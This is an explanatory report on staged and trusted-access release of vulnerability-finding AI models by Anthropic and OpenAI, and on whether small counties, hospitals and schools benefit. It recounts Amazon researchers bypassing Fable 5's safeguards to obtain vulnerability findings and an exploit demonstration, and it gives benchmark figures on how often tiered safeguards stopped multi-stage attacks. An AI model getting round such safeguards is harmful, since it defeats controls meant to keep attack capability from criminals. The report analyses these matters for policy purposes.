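# Whether Staged Access to Vulnerability-Finding AI Reaches Under-Resourced Defenders

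## What is staged access, and who are the under-resourced defenders?

Staged access means releasing an AI model to selected or verified users before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. AI companies have released their strongest models for finding software flaws this way since April 2026. Anthropic began by giving its model Claude Mythos Preview to large technology companies and other organizations that maintain critical software, under the terms in its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

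Those recipients have security teams. Small cities, rural hospitals, school districts and small firms often have few or no security staff and little money for security. These organizations are under-resourced defenders. Attackers target them too, and whether a better flaw-finding model helps them depends on several people each doing their part.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Suppose a county clerk keeps land deeds in a records program that the county bought from a small supplier. Residents upload scanned documents through a web page, and the program reads them using open-source (freely shared) code maintained by one unpaid volunteer. The code doesn't check whether a scan is as large as its file declares. A file that declares a false size overwrites part of the server's memory, and an attacker who builds the file carefully enough can run commands on the server.

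The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The specially built file is an exploit, a working method of attack that uses the vulnerability.

A security researcher notices the missing check while reading the code. She follows coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing it after an agreed delay. Publishing at once would alert criminals at the same time as the volunteer. Some suppliers pay outsiders a reward for such reports, called a bug bounty, but the volunteer has no money to offer one.

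The volunteer, known as an open-source maintainer, writes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. Many other programs use his code, and a patch made by the supplier or maintainer of such software is called an upstream fix. Before the patch can protect the county, the records supplier has to notice the new version, build it into its own product, test the result and send customers an update.

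The researcher then publishes the flaw, which becomes a CVE, a publicly listed vulnerability with its own identifier. Defenders then know what to install, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. The time between disclosure and the first known attack is called the time to exploit. If attacks begin, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, may add the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.

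The county is responsible for the last step. Its one IT employee has to learn that the update exists, find an evening when the clerk's office can do without the system, and install the update, which may break something. Or the county pays a managed service provider, a firm that runs computer systems or security for other organizations, to do this. Patch latency is the time between a patch's release and its installation.

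A defender is exposed to known attacks when its patch latency is longer than the time to exploit. Suppose the supplier releases the update and the public notice on the same day, criminals start using the flaw on day 10, and the county installs the update on day 45. For 35 days, a known attack works against the county. If the researcher had found the flaw sooner, all of these dates would be earlier, but the gap would still be 35 days. Finding it sooner would help a great deal, though, if criminals would otherwise have found the flaw first, because there would then be attacks and no patch to install. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about.

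Real cases are similar but larger. ITIF's *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes the 2023 MOVEit breach, in which an attacker used one flaw in a common file-transfer tool to expose data from more than 2,700 organizations, including state health, education and motor-vehicle departments. In 2025 Chinese state-backed groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, which many public bodies use to share documents. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 1,100 affected servers in state and local government, including some at public colleges and schools. When many small bodies run the same product, one fix to that product could in principle protect all of them, if somebody makes it in time and each of them installs it.

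### Why companies release these models in stages

Until the researcher writes her report, she and a criminal do the same work. Both search code for flaws, and both may build an exploit, she to prove that the flaw is real and the criminal to use it. A model that is good at this work therefore helps both of them.

Anthropic wrote that within a few weeks it had used Mythos Preview to identify thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing component used in many other programs. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without flagging it.

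Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure for these vulnerabilities, reporting them to the maintainers and describing them once patches existed. For many that were still unpatched, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a text. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but Anthropic can use it later to show that it had the details when it published the hash.

The main argument for staged access is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. If suppliers and maintainers have the model before then, they can find and fix flaws that criminals would otherwise find with the same kind of tool. Releasing the model to everyone on the same day would give up that head start. Defenders need more time than criminals because an attack requires only one unpatched server,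 while closing the flaw everywhere requires the volunteer, the supplier and every county to act.

Withholding such a model from everyone is also risky, because rival developers, open-source projects or a foreign intelligence service may develop the same capability anyway, and defenders would then be unprepared for it.

In 2025, policy researchers analyzed these trade-offs using a framework called differential access, which means shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The framework has three approaches along a continuum, with tighter access for more capable models.

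Promote Access suits lower-risk models. The developer releases the model openly, and may also encourage defenders to adopt it through early access or financial incentives. This leaves the developer with weak oversight of how people use it.

Manage Access is for the middle of the range. The developer checks who its users are and gives different groups different levels of access. In the framework's example, makers of operating systems and major security vendors get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security vendors, service providers and independent researchers get a version that will build a demonstration exploit but will not plan an attack campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary model with its safety blocks in place. This vetting is slow and expensive.

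Deny by Default is for models that could, for instance, give a poorly funded hacker the abilities of a nation-state. Only a few selected defenders get access, perhaps only inside a supervised environment. In the most extreme case, only the developer and governments have access.

Anthropic's April release was close to Deny by Default. The three-tier verification program the company opened in October 2026 looks more like Manage Access. It is a trusted-access program, in which an AI company gives vetted users a stronger model or fewer safety blocks for security work.

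Under the framework, developers decide which defenders qualify based on their maturity and criticality. Maturity covers how sound a defender's security already is and how readily it can adopt new AI tools. Criticality is how much other people depend on the defender. Defenders typically need to be more mature to get access to more capable models.

The rule makes sense because an organization that cannot protect its own passwords may let a thief get hold of a powerful hacking tool. But it is a problem for the county. The framework's baseline criteria include moderate security maturity, a way of overseeing how staff use the model, and a track record of resolving incidents, which together describe an organization with a security team. The framework does put low-maturity operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, among its first priorities and recommends extra support for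 them, but it is unclear how many could meet its baseline. Small businesses, which are low in both maturity and criticality, are not included in its example of managed access to a high-risk system.

The researchers warn that access tiers could widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced defenders. They propose favoring recipients whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security service providers. This approach depends heavily on that protection reaching poorly resourced defenders.

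### What under-resourced defenders have to work with

Local government in the United States is unusually well surveyed. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives state and local bodies shared security services. It regularly surveys these bodies about their own security. In the 2023 survey, 80% of participants had fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to StateScoop's *Local governments need more cyber funding, report finds*.

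Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, repeats this number as a figure for local governments and dates the survey to 2024. The number covers all participants, including state agencies, though most were local governments. The Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (2024) reports that they made up more than 3,000 of the 4,210 organizations in that round.

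"Fewer than five" also covers very different offices. A city with four security specialists can scan its own systems and argue with its suppliers. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security, however, described to StateScoop a city or county office with perhaps one dedicated IT or security employee, who spends the day on routine tasks and projects.

In the same survey, about 30% of local governments either did no cybersecurity work or did it informally, as things came up. The survey's maturity benchmark was met by 35% of local governments and 46% of state governments. The survey scores organizations from 1 to 7 and recommends a 5, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025), which summarizes the following round. In that round, 85% of the 4,151 participants were local. Participation is voluntary, so the governments that pay least attention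 to security are probably missing, and the true figures are probably somewhat worse.

Lack of money is the most common complaint. In the 2023 round, 70% of state and local respondents named funding as their top security concern. The Center for Internet Security's *New MS-ISAC Report Reveals Growing Cyber Threats to Local Infrastructure* reports that 68% of state and local bodies lack the budget for major security priorities. ITIF notes that many agencies have no security budget, so the IT department pays for security out of the money it uses to keep computers running.

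More money would not solve all of these defenders' problems. ITIF also describes commercial security tools designed for large IT teams and modern systems, and small agencies that lack the leverage to make a supplier fix a flaw quickly. Before Pennsylvania set up shared services, each of its 67 counties had built its own security measures.

School districts report much the same. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of school technology leaders, drew 607 responses between January and March 2026. About two-thirds of respondents said they had enough staff for ordinary technical support, but 65% said they lacked staff for cybersecurity, and 65% named the lack of a dedicated budget as a barrier. Respondents were judging their own staffing and may overstate the shortage. The headcounts are less subjective, and 78% of districts with fewer than 1,750 students have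 one to three IT employees of any kind. Three years earlier, in a survey covered by Education Week (2023), 66% of districts had no full-time cybersecurity position, and 64% spent 5% or less of their IT budget on security.

The evidence on hospitals comes largely from companies with something to sell or promote. A survey by the research firm Black Book, summarized in This Week Health's *Cybersecurity Crisis Looms for Rural Hospitals Amid Funding Cuts*, found that security budgets at small and rural hospitals were often less than 4% of IT spending and that 73% lacked adequate security infrastructure. Microsoft, which sells security products, has estimated that an independent 50-bed rural hospital would need $30,000 to $40,000 to deal with its biggest risks, HIPAA Journal reports.

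That is not a large sum next to the cost of an attack. *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape*, a Microsoft paper (Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, 2025), describes a 2020 attack on Sky Lakes Medical Center, a 90-bed hospital in Oregon. Criminals encrypted its systems and disrupted its clinical work for 28 days. The hospital refused to pay the ransom, rebuilt or replaced 2,500 computers and spent $10 million. Still, more than 429 rural hospitals were at high financial risk in 2022, and a hospital that may not make payroll can find it hard to spare $30,000.

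Small firms are harder to characterize. Burchfield and colleagues cite research finding that healthcare providers with fewer than 500 employees suffered disproportionately from attacks, but that research covers only one industry, and most small firms have well under 500 employees.

The same Microsoft paper makes a point that matters for all these groups: attackers frequently use known vulnerabilities for which a patch already exists. An organization that cannot keep up with the flaws on public lists gains little from a longer list. It needs someone to remove flaws on its behalf, or more time to do it itself. A flaw-finding model could help the invented county in five ways:

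- Direct access. The county gets the model and uses it to check its own systems.
- Upstream fixes. The volunteer or the records supplier uses the model, finds the missing check and patches it, and the county receives the patch in an ordinary update.
- Products and services. A security company or managed service provider builds the model into something that the county already buys.
- Subsidized programs. A government, a charity or an AI company pays for access, or for people who can use it on the county's behalf.
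- Delay to attackers. Restricted release keeps the strongest models away from criminals for a while, which gives the county's IT employee more time to install the patch even if nobody in the building has heard of the model.

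## Who has been given access so far?

OpenAI was the first to offer staged access. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work, with automated monitors that flag signs of hacking and sometimes hinder legitimate defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes how those defenders could get around the monitors. People who verified their identity could do higher-risk security work, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for using its models, intended for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

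Project Glasswing followed on April 7 and was much narrower, because Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic named eleven partners: seven technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. The first 50 or so participants included some US government agencies, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries*.

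Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in usage credits. An even split would come to about $2 million each, and several recipients are among the richest companies in the world. Open-source security organizations got a further $4 million in donations.

A week later OpenAI added tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber. Users who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on tasks such as vulnerability research. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, starting with vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. US government agencies could not yet use the new model.

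OpenAI later opened the program to federal, state and local government agencies, as Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. Cities could now apply, but the expansion came with no count of cities or counties admitted.

### June: expansion, then suspension

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organizations are in more than 15 countries and work in industries including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic worked on the expansion with the US government, existing partners and others in the security industry.

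Many of the new partners were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain code many other organizations rely on. The mention of water and healthcare therefore does not necessarily mean that small defenders in those sectors got access. A "water" partner could be a utility or a company that writes the software utilities use to run their pumps.

That month, Anthropic also set up a separate program of up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, which California and Texas joined. The program covered the company's publicly available models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, but not Mythos Preview, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each. A June 2 executive order directed federal agencies to make AI security tools easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local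 utilities to get, S&P Global reported. Neither the program nor the order admitted any small defenders to Glasswing.

On June 9, Anthropic released two new versions of the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable 5, which has strong blocks on security work, went on general sale, while Mythos 5, which has fewer blocks, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Those partners had Mythos 5 for three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would comply by disabling both models for every customer. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities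 in real time.

The dispute began when Amazon, a Glasswing partner, reported that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that this was routine defensive work and not unique to Mythos. The company tested several of its own older models and some from other developers, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The administration's position was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

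Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials also worried that Mythos had already gone to partners too closely linked to China, and that they apparently had a South Korean telecommunications provider in mind.

The order did not mention Mythos Preview, the older model, and Glasswing members were at first unsure whether they could keep using it. At least some could. Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, confirmed that it still had access, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, however, received an invitation to Glasswing and then learned that it could no longer have access.

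On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the order. His letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The organizations' names stayed private (Fatimah, 2026, in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). On the same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

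The government lifted the export controls on June 30, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its partners, at home and abroad. Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1, and Anthropic reported that day that access to both models was restored.

A small city lost nothing directly because it had never had access to Mythos 5. Its software suppliers may have lost a few weeks of access to the newer model, and those that kept Mythos Preview probably lost less. The episode mattered more because it changed who decides which organizations get access. From June onward, an organization could need approval from the US government as well as the AI company, and an invitation from the company was not enough for a foreign agency such as ENISA.

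### From invitations to applications

Glasswing had no public application form in its first months. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organizations lobbied Anthropic for places. This favored organizations that had a contact at the company or staff who could spend weeks pursuing one.

Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program alongside it, which reduced the safety blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models for security teams that passed its checks. The company expanded this program in August. It also began to offer Mythos 5's abilities through security companies' products and created a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

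By then, OpenAI had launched Daybreak, its current trusted-access program. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders the company's mainline models for common security tasks, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported on September 3 that thousands of people across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

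OpenAI's figure of 2,000 workspaces is ten times the size of Glasswing, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a workspace is an account shared by a group of people and one large company may have several. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the workspaces were Blue and how many were Red. Only Red users have something close to what Glasswing's members got, so most of the 2,000 could be using the same models that ordinary customers buy. OpenAI listed cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement as examples of participants.

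The September announcement was an attempt to widen that group. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access and support, with priority for water systems, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. It also announced a pilot with MS-ISAC to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders. That week, utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia, which together serve more than half of the US population, attended an OpenAI meeting. Attendance doesn't show that a utility has access, and utilities that together serve so many people are unlikely to be mostly small.

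On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into a single program with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened to applications. All three include Mythos 5.1, so applicants no longer needed a Glasswing place to get a Mythos model. They differ in what a user may do with it:

- The Defense tier covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reported flaws can apply.
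- The Red Team tier adds authorized attacks on an organization's systems to test them, and only organizations can apply.
- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks.

Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier, which has the least restricted access. Anthropic and the US government vet each of its members together, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The joint selection used in June therefore became a standing arrangement for this tier.

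Two days later Anthropic (2026) started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, engineers and threat research to people who protect power, water and transport systems. Anthropic also began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. The volunteer in the county example could sign up for those scans without running the model himself.

In the latest expansion of access, on November 30, verified security teams in the US public sector became able to use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud region for government work. Approved customers can also run it there on material covered by arms-export rules. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026) directs agencies to apply through the Cyber Verification Program. This removes an obstacle for a state agency that already runs its systems in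 GovCloud, but a county with one IT employee has no security team to verify and may well not use GovCloud.

### Whose names are public

Anthropic has never published a full list of Glasswing's members. Besides the eleven launch partners, it has identified Comcast and the government contractor Booz Allen as users of Mythos. Dragos has confirmed its own access.

Press reports name seven more organizations. According to ComplexDiscovery, the Financial Times cited a person familiar with the matter in naming Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, NATO and ENISA as part of the June expansion. ComplexDiscovery also says an earlier report had placed Okta in the first group. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government* adds KISA, South Korea's internet security agency.

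That makes 21 names for a program of about 200 organizations, which leaves roughly 180 undisclosed, or nine in ten.

Companies in the verification programs mostly announce their own participation. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that ArmorCode, which sells security software, joined Anthropic's program in August. Cycode announced that it had joined the same program, and Escape announced that it had joined both Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In its September announcement, OpenAI named none of its 2,000 organizations and workspaces.

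| Type of participant | Publicly named | Number | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, chip and telecom companies (Glasswing) | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Comcast, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom | 11 | Large to very large |
| Security companies (Glasswing) | CrowdStrike, Dragos, Okta, Palo Alto Networks | 4 | Large, except Dragos, which is mid-sized |
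| Banks (Glasswing) | JPMorganChase | 1 | Very large |
| Government contractors (Glasswing) | Booz Allen | 1 | Large |
| Open-source foundations (Glasswing) | Linux Foundation | 1 | Modest staff, worldwide reach |
| Public and international bodies (Glasswing) | ENISA (invited, then refused), KISA, NATO | 3 | National or international |
| Security companies (verification programs) | ArmorCode, Cycode, Escape | 3 | Smaller private firms |
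| Cities, counties, hospitals, school districts, local utilities, and small firms outside the security industry | None | 0 | |

The table leaves out California and Texas because their program used public models. It lists Google as a recipient, although Google also develops frontier models.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. A security company gains customers by announcing that it has a powerful model, while a hospital that announces it has just started looking for holes in its systems gains nothing and might attract criminals. Security companies are therefore probably overrepresented among the public names, and the undisclosed 180 may include a few hospitals or utilities, though these are unlikely to be small, given how Anthropic described the organizations it chose.

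### The 100-million-people rule

Anthropic wrote in June that a successful attack on the code maintained by any of Glasswing's partners could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is the clearest account the company has given of how it selected partners, but it is looser than a cutoff because "most" allows exceptions and Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimates.

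The county with the land-records program writes almost no code, and if it has 40,000 residents, an attack on everything it runs would directly affect about that many people. If the records supplier serves 60 counties of that size, an attack on its code could affect 2.4 million people, still about one-fortieth of the threshold. Even the government of California, with around 39 million residents, would fall well short if only its own residents counted. Microsoft passes easily because its code runs nearly everywhere. The volunteer's scan-reading code might also pass if enough popular programs include it, though he would also have to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

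An organization scores highly on this measure when many others depend on its code. Few depend on code from small users, so almost none of them can qualify, however badly an attack would hurt them. The county fails both tests from the differential access framework, criticality (measured here by the 100 million figure) and maturity (measured by the security requirements).

There is a good argument for admitting suppliers rather than their customers. If Anthropic can safely admit only 200 organizations, admitting a supplier with 10,000 small customers might protect all of them, while admitting one of those customers protects only that customer. On this view, the county is better off if its suppliers have the model than if it has the model itself.

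But how well this works depends on the county's suppliers. Windows and the web browser come from companies on the list. The land-records, jail-management and water-billing software may come from firms with a few dozen customers each. None of those firms comes close to 100 million people on its own, even if together they hold a large share of the country's local records. A supplier's fix also wouldn't help with the county's own mistakes, such as leaving a default password on a server.

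The measure also counts how many people an attack would reach, but not how much the partner needed help. Apple and Google already had teams looking for flaws, whereas a small supplier may have nobody doing so. The same model might therefore improve the small supplier's code more, although fewer people would benefit. It is hard to say which effect is larger without knowing what each company would have found without the model.

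### What the companies say about their choices

Anthropic said it kept the group small mainly because adequate safeguards were lacking. In June it wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require safeguards strong enough to stop criminals and precise enough to let defenders work, and that as far as it knew, no developer had built them. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Because time was short, it started with the code that the most people depend on.

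The company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 organizations in Glasswing in June were at most about one in a thousand of these. The company planned to give priority for the next places to more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

OpenAI said it rejected this kind of selection. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters in April. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told Gold that help with cyber defense should not be reserved for the Fortune 50 or for companies that can afford to pay. But OpenAI also checks who its users are, and it too gave its most permissive model first to security vendors and researchers. Its approach differs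 mostly in degree. OpenAI admits many more organizations and uses tiers to decide which of them get the strongest tools.

Both companies also have commercial reasons to be selective. Axios pointed out that selective access lets them keep dangerous abilities away from criminals while earning money from their best models, at a time when both were considering going public. Some of Glasswing's reported members are Anthropic investors, including Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. This overlap is weak evidence of favoritism, because Samsung's phones and SK Hynix's memory chips are so widely used that both companies could plausibly have met the 100 million figure anyway. Large suppliers are more likely than a county to be investors, customers and critical infrastructure all at once, and Anthropic could have admitted them for any of these reasons.

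## Can a small organization qualify for access and make use of it?

A county with one IT employee can apply to Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programs and has a good chance of getting into the lowest tier of each, but doing something useful with the model is harder.

The county can do some of the work without applying. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, lists tasks that anyone can still do with the company's generally available models, such as looking for vulnerabilities in their own source code, patching known issues and sorting security alerts. Anthropic has written, however, that the safeguards on those models block most cyber work. Verification is for people whose work goes further, such as taking malware apart or proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

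### Anthropic's three tiers

The conditions below come from the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An API is the interface through which other programs use a model, and multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations whose staff attack systems to test them | Organizations authorized to test critical systems such as power grids |
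| Plan | Any paid plan, or the API | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Identity check | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organizations add legal name, address and registration number | Same as for organizations in Defense | Same, plus an in-depth review with the US government |
| Security controls | MFA; API keys replaced weekly; stricter from December 15 | Phishing-resistant MFA, weekly key replacement, company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
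| Evidence of expertise | A description of the security work | Depends on the applicant: for example certifications, published work or a redacted test report | Authority to test such systems, and a list of what the Red Team tier blocks |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Defense is the only tier the county could realistically enter. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, it is open to critical infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities. A county office would probably qualify too, since government teams can apply and the tier is meant for employees who regularly do security work. However, someone who also handles general IT support may not do security work regularly enough. If Anthropic rejects the application,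 the county can reapply after seven days.

The Red Team tier is out of the county's reach. Companies must show proof of a security program, such as a certificate or a long-running bug bounty. Anthropic asks somewhat less of government teams, but the county would still have to name a testing team and its leader, and show certifications or past work. If it relies on outside testers, the testing firm has to apply instead.

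This matters because the tiers allow very different things. Todd reports Anthropic's results on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. The safeguards stopped the generally available model at the first prompt every time. With Defense Access they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50. So the county would get Mythos but mostly couldn't use it to attack the county's own network the way a criminal would. The test is weak evidence about ordinary defensive work, such as confirming that a single flaw is real, where Defense Access may make more of a difference.

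### The sign-in rules that start on December 15

Defense applicants can currently use any kind of MFA, including a code sent to a phone. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require a phishing-resistant kind. With ordinary MFA, a criminal can set up a fake login page, capture an employee's password and code, and use them on the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant MFA uses a physical security key or a passkey, which is a secret stored on a device. Both work only on the real site, and the employee has no code to type into a fake one.

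Anthropic will also stop accepting static or long-lived API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to identify the customer it belongs to. Anyone who copies a key from a script or shared folder can use the model as that customer until the key expires. In this case, the thief would get a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with the system described in its *Workload Identity Federation*. The county's program first proves its identity through a service the county already runs, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta. Anthropic then checks that proof and issues a short-lived credential.

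The API rule should be easy for a small office to meet. An employee who signs in to Claude through a browser doesn't use an API key. Developers can also work interactively without one by using a login command, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). The county would need the more complicated setup only if it wanted scans to run unattended. There seem to be no good figures on how small organizations handle API keys, but many probably have no keys to replace.

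There is some evidence on how many small businesses use MFA. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, worked with CISA to survey 1,000 leaders of businesses with up to about a thousand employees. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026) reports that 86.8% of these businesses had some form of MFA, but only 51.1% required it on all key accounts. Phishing-resistant methods are much rarer. In Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025), the share of users with these methods rose from 8.6% to 14.0% in a year. Okta sells sign-in software, and its figures cover its own customers, who have already paid for an identity service. The figures are also old, since SC Media dates the report's data on password use to January 2025. The share has probably grown since, but I would be surprised if most small organizations met the new rule today.

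A county with one IT employee may need only a security key and a spare to meet the requirement for phishing-resistant sign-in. Meeting it is harder if the county already has a Team plan, because Anthropic applies Defense Access to every user on the plan. If 40 office workers share the plan, all 40 get the weaker safeguards and need phishing-resistant sign-in. The county would do better to open a separate account for its IT employee.

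### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, loosens safeguards on some mainline models for defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking that a patch works. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for authorized attacks and exploit development. It includes a specialized model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but access to the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red.

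OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, unless the organization has Red. A Blue user has to use an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol, for work that those safeguards block. Anthropic's lowest tier is more generous in this respect, since it includes Mythos 5.2.

Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI does not accept a passkey stored in software, and it disables passwords and ordinary email recovery on these accounts. It warns that someone who loses every key and every recovery code may lose the account permanently. Organizations apply through a separate process, and OpenAI's Daybreak guide gives no target review time for it. Even after approval, Daybreak is off by default. An administrator has to enable it for the employee, who then has to switch it on before making a request, though in the county one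 person holds both roles.

The prices favor governments. Under the agreement in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), federal, state, local and tribal governments pay no license fee (normally $15 per user per month) and get 50% off usage. There is no minimum commitment, and the terms run from October 1, 2026, to the end of 2028. OpenAI also promised to approve every verified government entity for Blue at half the commercial price. Governments can request Red at the standard price.

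A private hospital or a small firm doesn't get this discount. It can ask for subsidized credits through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which is aimed at critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. A ten-person accounting firm is in none of these groups, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee applicants eligibility or funding.

### A county is approved and looks for something to scan

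Suppose the county with the land-records program applies for Defense Access. Its IT employee opens a Team account with a county email address, shows a photo ID, enters the county's legal details and describes the security work. Anthropic approves the application two days later, and access to Mythos 5.2 turns on automatically. The employee then has to decide what to check with it.

The county owns very little code. It has some scripts that move files between departments, a set of database reports, and a building-permit form that a former employee wrote for its website. For this code, the model can read the source, point out a flaw, explain how an attacker would reach it, and write a patch, which the current employee can install without asking anyone. The permit form is the best place to start because anyone on the internet can reach it.

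But the employee could have done most of this with a public model. Defense Access mainly adds help with confirming that a suspected flaw is real. It doesn't include the Mythos scans in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's whole codebase and suggests patches. Anthropic offers those scans to customers on Enterprise plans, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

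Most of the county's software is bought, and the suppliers keep the source code, so the model can't read it. The model can still compare the county's products and version numbers with public lists of CVEs, work out which updates are missing, and draft a pointed email to a supplier. It may also be able to analyze the compiled programs that suppliers deliver, but the results are harder for a non-specialist to check, and the license may forbid the analysis.

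Attacking a running copy of the program would be penetration testing, which belongs in the Red Team tier. If the supplier hosts the program on its own servers, the county would also need the supplier's permission. Anthropic's basic approval covers an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, and OpenAI allows users to test only systems they own or are authorized to test.

The scan-reading code inside the land-records program is open source, so the employee could download it and ask the model to look for flaws, and might well find the missing size check. But the employee would first have to know that the program contains this code. The county would then have to report the flaw and wait for the volunteer to write a patch and for the supplier to ship it.

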